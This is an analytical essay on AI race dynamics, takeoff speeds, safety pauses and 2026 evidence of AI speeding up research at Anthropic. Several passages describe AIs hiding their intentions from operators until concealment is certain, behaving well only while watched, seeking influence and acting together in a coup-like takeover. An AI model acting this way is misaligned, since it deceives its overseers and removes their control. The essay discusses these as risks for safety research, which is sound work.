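Adding teams makes a disaster more likely when teams have either no information about capabilities or full information. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But the risk in such a race is already small, so this gives little reason to encourage more competitors.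 Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful step would be to persuade teams to merge.

They also recommended reducing enmity, by building trust or agreeing on common aims. To do this, Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* that firms promise to share with everybody any annual profits above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars. The promise would cost a firm almost nothing while such profits seemed very unlikely, and its competitors would have less to lose if it won. He wanted such arrangements to begin before anybody knew who the leader would be, since a clear frontrunner would have less reason to share. Brundage complained that the book did not explain how to get competing companies to cooperate, for instance by investing in one another. Timing is another difficulty, because companies take the prospect of trillion-dollar profits seriously only when some of them already expect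 to earn the money.

#### What the model assumes

The model assumes that only the first AI matters, so it can't be evidence for the winner-take-all premise. A team that finishes second has no influence on the outcome, even if its AI is nearly as good and arrives only a week later. This assumption would be reasonable after a very fast takeoff, but much less so if several projects went through takeoff together.

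The model also allows only one launch. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and the winner's AI either succeeds or causes a disaster. No team tries a weaker system first and fixes its faults, and no government steps in after a frightening accident. The model doesn't include time, so a week's pause is no different from a year's, and a project can't stop and then catch up. Safety reduces a team's score, and a month of testing counts the same way as a restriction that makes the finished AI less useful.

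The model also assumes that a team's chance of avoiding a disaster is proportional to its safety level, so a team with half the maximum safety has half the maximum chance. This is close to Fox and Sotala's view of imperfect precautions. But if Yudkowsky was right that a nearly safe AI is almost as deadly as a careless one, a leader that settled for a safety level of 0.5 would have gained very little by winning.

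Armstrong and colleagues presented the model as simple and named several ways to refine it, including varying the enmity between teams and adding uncertainty about how safe each team is. Later modellers have relaxed some of its assumptions. Its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure *e* or *μ* for a real company. But the model does show that a race can end in disaster even when every team would take complete precautions if it were sure of winning anyway.

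### Openness and narrow leads

In the formula *d*/*e*, a smaller lead reduces safety, as does greater enmity. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered how leads would change if AI developers published their source code and scientific ideas as they worked. He expected the final stages of the race to become closer, because projects with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them could stay near the front.

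He thought this would make controlling AI harder in two ways. First, a leading project might no longer be able to pause. Some safety work may be possible only after the rest of the AI exists, and he gave the example of a control method that takes a further six months to design, build and test. In a close race, a team that did this work might lose the lead to a less careful one. Second, a larger field makes it harder for all the teams to agree to wait.

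A leading project might also be unable to adopt safety measures that make its AI perform worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, its owners need a large lead to use it at all. With that lead, they could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to find a better method or organise an international agreement against the unsafe version.

One advantage of openness is that it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. This was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom took this seriously but was not persuaded that a world of many AIs would be easier to control. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. Even if they kept one another in check, he argued, they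 would not necessarily protect people, just as competition among humans had done little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

Bostrom did not claim to have settled whether openness is good overall, and the race model suggests that it could either increase or reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues had listed sharing discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. If openness halves both the lead and the enmity, *d*/*e* stays the same and the leader can be as careful as before.

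The effect also depends on what the projects share. Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods was probably good whichever outcome people feared. If a careful project publishes an easier way to make an AI safe, its rivals can take more precautions without falling behind. The project also loses much less of its lead than it would by publishing a way to make an AI more powerful.

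## Gradual takeoff turns a fatal delay into a running cost, 2018–2022

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the first AI affects the outcome. Paul Christiano had already doubted in Grace's reading group that AI would give anybody a decisive strategic advantage. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), a blog post that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated passage by passage, he argued that AI strong enough to take over the world would arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI had already transformed. If he was right, a project that stops for safety falls behind in a continuing contest rather than losing everything to whoever finishes next. The damage depends on how far behind it falls and how fast everybody is moving.

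### A slightly worse AI comes first

Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes Christiano as taking over "the gradualist torch" from Hanson. Hanson had argued that rivals would copy the leading project, while Christiano argued that the rivals would already have something nearly as good.

His short summary, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, rests this on two claims. It is easier to build a worse version of a thing than a better one, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. He thought this reasoning had an excellent record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. (A bomb with slightly too little uranium doesn't make a slightly smaller explosion.)

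The incentive to invest strengthens the argument. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, half as much money would almost certainly have bought an AI that could radically change the world. Somebody would have built it, because its owners would have enjoyed six months of enormous profits. A rival could also have spent less money, sooner, on a large military advantage and used it to seize what the leader had. Christiano thought an AI slightly weaker than the strongest would almost certainly have been enough to dominate the world of 2018, but by the time such an AI existed, others would have AI too.

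Christiano proposed a test to separate the two views. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. At the 3 to 4 per cent he quoted for recent years, doubling takes about two decades, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in modern economic history. In a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a sustained period at 30 per cent.

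Kokotajlo looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in estimates of world output over past centuries. In the closest medieval case, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, the same four-to-one ratio as in the test. The case did not strictly count because output had doubled earlier, and he doubted that it was comparable because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

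Christiano did not claim to be certain that takeoff would be gradual. He later put the chance of a takeoff that would fail his test at around 30 per cent, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected at 10 to 20 per cent.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains a weakness in the test by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster, it hardly affects total growth until shortly before it takes over. Suppose that it quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. In the four years before output first doubles within a year, the economy grows by about 4, 5, 12 and 36 per cent. Compounded, that is 67 per cent, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test, although AI has improved at the same rate throughout. A project that wanted to know how much warning it would get should therefore watch AI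 itself and not wait for the economic statistics.

Christiano also had an answer to Yudkowsky's favourite example, the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving descendants, not for being useful, and the ability to do science appeared in humans as a side effect. AI developers try to make every system useful, so he expected usefulness to improve more smoothly. An AI as far along as a chimpanzee would be very different from one, because its builders would have spent years making it good at jobs people pay for.

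### "Everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds"

Yudkowsky read *Takeoff Speeds* in September 2021 and wrote down his objections as he went. His main view was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no stage of 30 or 3,000 per cent growth in between.

He thought growth would stay ordinary because small amounts of extra cleverness mostly don't raise economic output. In his view, people could already design a vaccine in a day but then waited years for permission to sell it, so an AI that cut the day to an hour would make no difference. Governments could raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more houses, but they had chosen not to, so he saw no reason why they would let AIs build the houses. He thought the company that ended the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, but still be a few years from getting it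 approved when everyone died.

His other reason was that machines that differ only slightly can have very different effects. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical and did nothing of interest. None of the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes was a working aeroplane that just flew 80 per cent slower. Yudkowsky asked where one could find a company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

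He gave an example that matters more for safety. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean from its operators has a good reason to do nothing suspicious, since they would catch it. Perhaps only two hours later, a slight growth in its abilities could make it certain that it can hide everything. It would then no longer have that reason, and its behaviour would change completely.

This is a good argument against inferring smooth effects from smooth progress, but a weaker one for any particular date or speed, since the gap between 95 and 100 per cent concealment could also take four years to close. Yudkowsky accepted that his scenarios were only possibilities and said he did not depend on any one of them. He offered them to show that a precursor could have most of the technology and little of the impact.

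Christiano answered that people would use AI to improve AI before it overtook human researchers, and that the effect would be visible. At some point, people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people could alone. AI might double the pace again in six months, and then again in three. It would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so its first important doublings would take something like a year. He saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds. If a machine could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, another machine years earlier could have gone through one in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom".

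The gradual takeoff Christiano describes can still end very abruptly. If AI capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within two years. After 21 months AI is eight times as capable as when it started, and all the remaining doublings happen in the next three months. People would have well over a year of clear evidence, followed by a few weeks in which nobody could organise anything.

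The two men also disagreed about whether anybody could get far ahead without competitors noticing. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's forecast leaves no room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, things that can be known but that hardly anyone knows yet. It requires every profitable path towards AGI to be so well known, and so crowded with investors, that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the right one before others had spent a hundred million. Many great inventions came from places where few people were looking, including the Wright brothers' plane, which was built on a trivial budget compared with the world's spending on vehicles.

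Christiano replied that such surprises happen mostly in neglected fields. He thought DeepMind had pulled ahead in Go because it was a large laboratory entering a field where single programmers had set the standard. He expected that by the time anyone built AGI, trillions of dollars would have gone into the relevant research and researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He conceded that his view would come closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI in AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

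Both men gave this last concession too little attention. A long ban on using AI for AI research is a kind of safety delay. If everyone observes it while hardware keeps improving, the first project to break it could move very quickly, and the delay would have helped cause the fast takeoff that makes delays dangerous.

### A bet that could not pay out

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before the catastrophe, and suggested betting on that. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that growth of that size from widespread AI would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win the bet until everybody was dead. They stopped for the night without agreeing on terms.

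Christiano was more willing to make predictions on smaller questions. He expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code, to rise quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Coding tools did improve gradually, as Christiano predicted, but they earned far more than he guessed. World output has not yet grown by 10 per cent in a year. Both men would expect this, though Christiano only until AI becomes much stronger.

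Christiano's prediction about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was less accurate. He estimated in 2021 that Nvidia's lead let it charge about ten times what its chips cost to make, and he expected competitors such as Google to erode that lead. Five years later Nvidia was still far ahead, and much richer. This gives some support to Yudkowsky, because it shows that a company can keep a lead for years even in an industry that attracts enormous investment. But although Nvidia's lead brought it profits, it came nowhere close to giving the company control of other important technologies, and Nvidia sold its chips to nearly all the competing AI projects.

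### What three months cost

For someone who expects a fast takeoff with a single winner, the important safety question is whether a careful project will finish first. It has to complete one large piece of work within its lead, after which its AI can deal with latecomers. If many projects stay in the contest, none gets far enough ahead to do this. With each new version, a careful project has to run tests, turn away some customers, and slow its systems down so that people can monitor them. The question is then whether it can sustain this safety tax while competing with projects that skip these steps.

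The effect of a delay depends heavily on the rate of growth. If one of two equally capable rivals stops for three months to make its AI safer while the other carries on, and both then grow at the same rate, the careful project stays three months behind. Its share of their combined capability is 1/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the factor by which a project grows in three months.

| How fast each project grows | Rival's capability relative to the careful project's | Careful project's share |
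|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 1.07 times | 48% |
| Tenfold a year | 1.8 times | 36% |
| Doubling every month | 8 times | 11% |

At 30 per cent growth a year, which would be excellent for an ordinary company, the careful project loses two percentage points by pausing. It would be hard to call that fatal. At tenfold growth a year, the careful project is clearly weaker, but it can still bargain, find allies and sell its products. A rival eight times as capable might be able to disable it, depending on how well the careful project can defend itself.

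If the careful project never pauses, but safety work permanently slows its growth from 30 per cent a year to 27, it still has 49 per cent of the total after one year, 44 per cent after ten and 24 per cent after fifty. In a little under three years, it falls further behind than the three-month pause would have left it. A single pause leaves the project behind by a fixed length of time, while slower growth widens the gap every year, so a project that expects a long contest should worry more about small permanent slowdowns than about an occasional long pause.

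Erosion this slow gives people, including governments, time to react. If nine projects accept the 3-point tax and a tenth does not, and all ten start out equal, the careless one has 12 per cent of the total after ten years and needs about 94 years to reach half. But the careful nine would probably drop the tax before then. Each can see that it would grow faster without the tax, and so can investors. If one project drops it, the remaining eight have a stronger reason to follow. This race to the bottom changes what the careful projects do, so it can be much faster than the erosion calculated from growth rates alone.

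An agreement to pause is worth more under gradual takeoff than in a winner-take-all race. If both rivals in the table stop for three months, each keeps half. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that agreements should be easiest while only a handful of laboratories are at the frontier, before commercial incentives strengthen, barriers to entry fall, and staff leave to found new laboratories. Slow takeoff makes agreement harder in one respect, because profitable early AI attracts newcomers.

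These shares measure influence and are nearly useless for estimating the chance of extinction. A careless project with a tenth of the world's AI capability may still be able to kill everybody. Yudkowsky made this argument against gradual takeoff in general. When given a hypothetical in which AI first doubled the world economy over four years, he replied, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He expected somebody to build an AI that destroys the world if several projects had similar technology, or if much more than six months passed between an AI that could transform the world and a lasting means of preventing the world's destruction.

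His argument works only if the careful majority can't restrain the careless minority or defend against it. A majority with good AI would have tools that nobody has today, such as better inspection, better computer security and a lot of money to buy out or bribe a reckless competitor. But it must use them while somebody can still stop the worst project, so a gradual takeoff helps mainly if people use the time.

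### What people do with a warning

People who prefer a gradual takeoff expect it to be safer because weaker systems will go wrong before stronger ones do, in ways that are frightening but survivable. Researchers can then study real machines instead of imagining them, and legislators who ignored a theoretical danger may respond once it has caused deaths or financial losses. Christiano expected that everybody would "probably" be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, and thought that safety plans should assume such a world.

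Yudkowsky thought this described how people like Christiano would react, and he compared it with governments' response to Covid. The disease came in visible waves and the benefits of faster vaccination were obvious, yet regulators still moved at a leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. The world did react, but hardly any of the measures he thought urgent even came up for discussion.

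He also doubted that people would recognise a warning. He expected that before any AI understands its situation well enough to deceive its operators consistently, a weaker one will partly understand and will avoid some of the actions its operators would notice and dislike. He expected the operators to be pleased that it had learned what they think is bad. Even if they recognised the danger and stopped, he did not expect them to be able to fix it, and somebody else would keep building AI.

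The comparison with Covid is discouraging but probably proves less than he wanted. Governments closed schools, borders and much of the economy within weeks, which few people would have forecast in 2019. Their response was large, though often badly aimed. A frightening AI accident might likewise produce strict laws that don't address the real danger, and a careful project could then have to pay for both its own precautions and the legally required ones, with only its own doing any good.

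Warnings also tend to help with faults that people can see. If a chatbot insults its users, its makers find out the same day and have a strong commercial reason to correct it. But if an AI behaves well only because its operators are watching, a longer takeoff gives them more months of misleading evidence that it is safe.

### Losing control without a winner

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes, in two parts, how a gradual takeoff could end badly without any project rushing to seize power. It matters little in either part who is ahead.

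The first part starts from the fact that it is easier to train a machine to achieve something measurable than something people actually want. Reported crimes are easier to measure than crime, and reported satisfaction is easier to measure than whether a life is going well. As AI improves, companies and governments get better at improving the numbers. For a while people notice when the numbers differ from what they want, and they correct the targets. But the corrections become harder as the systems grow more complicated, and any firm or country that declines to use the systems falls behind. In the end human reasoning has very little influence over where society is going, although most things are still improving by the official measures.

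The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a system that seeks influence for its own reasons may score well because pleasing its trainers helps it gain influence. Training could therefore produce such systems without anyone intending it. They could do useful work for years while taking over more and more of the economy, armies and infrastructure. Then a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, makes several of them fail at once, others respond badly to the disturbance, and people discover that they can no longer run things without the AIs. Christiano thought this could happen quite suddenly after a long, gradual build-up.

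In both stories, a month's pause by one company does almost nothing for safety, and there is no finish line for a careful project to reach first. It would help if most companies kept some work in human hands, gave up some measurable performance, and replaced systems that nobody understands, for as long as the danger lasts. But a company that did any of these things alone would fall behind its competitors. The argument that a careful project will lose therefore still applies, except that the project now loses customers and influence a little at a time, and giving up one more precaution may be sensible at every step.

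But when the loss is slow, there are also more chances to stop it. A government can't stop an intelligence explosion within days of its start, but in a gradual takeoff it can impose the same safety requirements on every company it governs, as it already does with building codes and food hygiene, so that no company is put at a disadvantage by complying. Competition between countries is harder to deal with, and Christiano's essay does not show that anybody would manage it.

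### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued against the comforting conclusion some people drew, that a gradual takeoff rules out a single winner. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster.

He used military examples to argue that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he meant that one new ship could defeat the whole combined fleet of the older type. Later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only their ammunition supply would limit the newer ones. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a 400-point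 advantage means winning about nine games in ten. He also pointed to the colonial empires, arguing that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stopped it.

No country was ever thirty years ahead of all the others, so Kokotajlo had to explain why an AI project might gain an equivalent lead. Britain had tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. He thought a single project could keep secrets much better than a whole economy, and would need to keep them for less time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", live on money from investors or governments, and use everyone else's published research while hiding their own.

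The analogies are weaker than they seem. Readers objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on foreign fuel and other supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided, so its tanks might soon have stopped. Unlike an AI project, a great power also starts out as a sizeable part of the world. Kokotajlo replied to this kind of point in his later review, saying that he imagined a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it. The company would use lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, quite possibly after its own AIs had taken it over.

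He also made an arithmetic error. He supposed that the leader's advantage might narrow to six months, and equated this with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. If change is ten to a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years of that progress. By his own standard of thirty years, a six-month lead would be enough only if change were at least sixty times as fast.

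Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he recommended leaving the original post out of a collection of the year's best writing, and noted that none of his critics had spotted the problem. As the first section explained, he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the field makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader is a year ahead, with 100 discoveries that nobody else knows. If the field speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. If the leader makes a tenth of the new discoveries and hides them all, a year later it will have 200 secrets but a lead of only about ten weeks.

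He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. In the comments he went further, saying that his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the less likely any one project is to dominate.

The same correction changes how far a pause sets a project back. If the careful one of the two equal rivals stops for three months while both are growing at 30 per cent a year, its share falls to 48 per cent. Growth later speeds up until capability doubles every month. If each project improves only through its own secret work, the careful one follows the same path three months late, and its share eventually falls to 11 per cent. But if the acceleration comes from research that both can use, the careful project keeps its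 48 per cent, and the three-month gap shrinks to about three days. An early pause can therefore do much more damage to a project's position in a secretive field than in an open one, even if nobody notices the difference at the time.

Kokotajlo still thought a single winner was possible. He believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive if somebody could keep it, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably keep it. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that smaller groups such as companies could do the same.

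By the time of the review, Kokotajlo cared less about who might dominate whom and more about points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a disaster even if it has not happened yet. The scenario he found most plausible was a version of the second part of *What failure looks like*, in which powerful AIs decide that the time is right and act together against the people they work for. He compared it to a coup. In that scenario, a careful project's deadline is the last date on which people could still replace those systems. That date could pass while several companies are competing on nearly equal terms and the economy is growing normally.

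## How long takeoff might last, and whether a lead of months would decide it

A project deciding how long to spend on safety needs a rough estimate of how many months a takeoff would last, which the labels "fast" and "slow" don't provide. In 2023 Tom Davidson estimated the length in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He treated AI progress as the result of how much computing power developers use and how efficiently their software uses it. He expected about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs and AI that could do all of them.

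Bostrom would call Davidson's three-year takeoff moderate. If a rival began such a takeoff six months before a careful project did, the rival would be only a sixth of the way through when the careful project started. But Davidson's three years end when AI can do every job, so they leave out the time from there to superintelligence. They are also based on what AI could do if people let it, and employers may take much longer to hand over the work.

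Forecasters now revise their estimates of how long takeoff might last as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published a new model of timelines and takeoff speeds in December 2025 and updated its timelines in April and August 2026.

### Better software on the same chips

Chip factories take years to build, but developers can run a better algorithm on the chips they already have. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson asked whether this could make takeoff much shorter. They imagined AI that could do all the research needed to improve AI. It would make its own software more efficient, so the same chips could run more or cleverer AI researchers, which would improve the software again. If progress kept accelerating this way, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

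Whether AI software progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers double the efficiency of their own software. The same chips can now run 2,000 of them, but the next doubling is harder because the researchers have already used the easiest ideas. If the return is one, the extra researchers just make up for the extra difficulty, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if the return is above one, and more if it is below one.

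The difference grows quickly. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and twice the effort produces discoveries twice as fast. With a return of two, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 21 months. With a return of one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the software would be only eight times as efficient after three and a half years.

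Yudkowsky's reactor had a similar threshold, but nobody knew how to measure its *k* for an AI. Researchers can, however, estimate the return to software research from past progress, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) did this for recent years in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability had fallen by about two-thirds a year, so efficiency had roughly tripled each year. Research effort, which includes staff and computers for experiments, had also roughly tripled each year. That puts the return at about one, which is the threshold, so a small error in either figure could change whether the return is above or below it.

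#### Where the loop could stop

The 71 per cent calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. That may be wrong if they must share the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. Thousands of extra AI researchers would not help much if they spent their time waiting for a computer. They might compensate by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, but economists who tried to measure how far researchers can replace experiments got inconclusive results.

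Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they help. There is evidence that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until a company has enough chips to use it, so if the company's supply of chips were fixed, its models would eventually stop improving however good its AI researchers became. Eth and Davidson also considered training time. A company that needs three months to train each new model cannot complete the loop every week unless it finds a way to train faster or to improve the model it already has.

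AI will probably also be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose that training involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process becomes less than twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

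A stalled loop could start again if the owners spent their profits on more chips, but that would be slower, and other people could block it. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software explosion could therefore be fast but still stop early. If it made AI ten times as efficient within two months and then stalled for lack of chips, it might not get anywhere near superintelligence.

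### Whether the loop is running

In 1965 Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because even full automation of AI research would not be enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. An acceleration could also begin before full automation. They therefore asked how much each improvement in AI now adds to the research that produces the next one.

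They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI uses to combine many test results into one score. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is one, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points double the effective research effort, which means about 15 per cent more research for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that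 it seemed to be strengthening.

This conclusion depends heavily on their estimate that software efficiency triples each year. They also list an estimate of tenfold growth for everything that goes into a model. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, which AI has already passed. But they thought the engineers' fourfold gain was very likely an overestimate, and a smaller gain would make it less likely that AI has passed either threshold. Two of them called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

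A feedback loop that is too weak to run away can still speed up progress a great deal. If the true figure is 9 per cent and the threshold is 15, each gain in ability leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large, and so on. Including the first gain, the total is 2.5 times the first gain alone, so AI progress would eventually be two and a half times as fast as it would be without the loop. Progress would slow again if companies stopped adding people and chips at the old rate.

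#### Two years of progress in one

In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), reports that METR's overall judgement was a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that its best guess was that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of them could explain why it had lasted.

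Researchers at Anthropic still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant. Those with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic, that doubling would meet the threshold if the staff's estimates were right and the newer model were no more than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and even if the researchers did become that much more productive, research would speed up by less because it also needs computing power.

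Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' output without relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. All of them implied that the agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the assumption about quality looks generous, since AI can write a lot of unnecessary code.

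METR's figure can't show whether a doubled pace means that the loop has begun to run away. A loop at half the critical strength would eventually double the pace and leave it there (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), but a loop above the critical strength would also pass through a doubling on its way up. One can tell them apart only by watching how the pace changes next, and ideally by comparing it with how quickly the company adds staff and chips.

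The two possibilities lead to very different takeoffs. If Anthropic keeps moving at twice the old speed, ten years' worth of progress will take five years. But suppose the pace doubles again with every two years' worth of progress. The last two years' worth took twelve months, so the next would take six, then three, and so on, and the whole series would finish within a year. Cotra (2026) also argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. One observed change of pace is very little to extrapolate from, though METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent another.

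Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes the company's progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. In August it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but did not find that AI had doubled its pace for a sustained period. By November it was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

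METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A company can therefore be unsure for months whether its own takeoff has begun, which complicates any plan to pause at the start of one.

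#### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what caused the speed-up, which is the main question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who defended the removals on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, and the second is what one would expect from a company that thinks a lead matters.

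*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits from seeming close to something enormous. That incentive is a good reason to want the evidence published, but METR reached its own conclusions, and a finding that leads people to call for regulation can hurt a share sale as well as help it.

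*Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee's essay about the reaction to the report, notes that some sceptics attributed Anthropic's progress to spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. But companies also need chips to run experiments and automated researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI is speeding up research by using far more chips, the feedback is real but depends on hardware as well as software, and it will slow when growth in the supply of chips slows.

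Public evidence also shows less acceleration than Anthropic's internal evidence. Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, according to the think tank IFP. The difference probably arises because METR could include three unreleased models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The acceleration is much clearer with these models included, so outsiders might not notice a takeoff until it is well under way.

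METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than most work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that no disclosed AI system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors.

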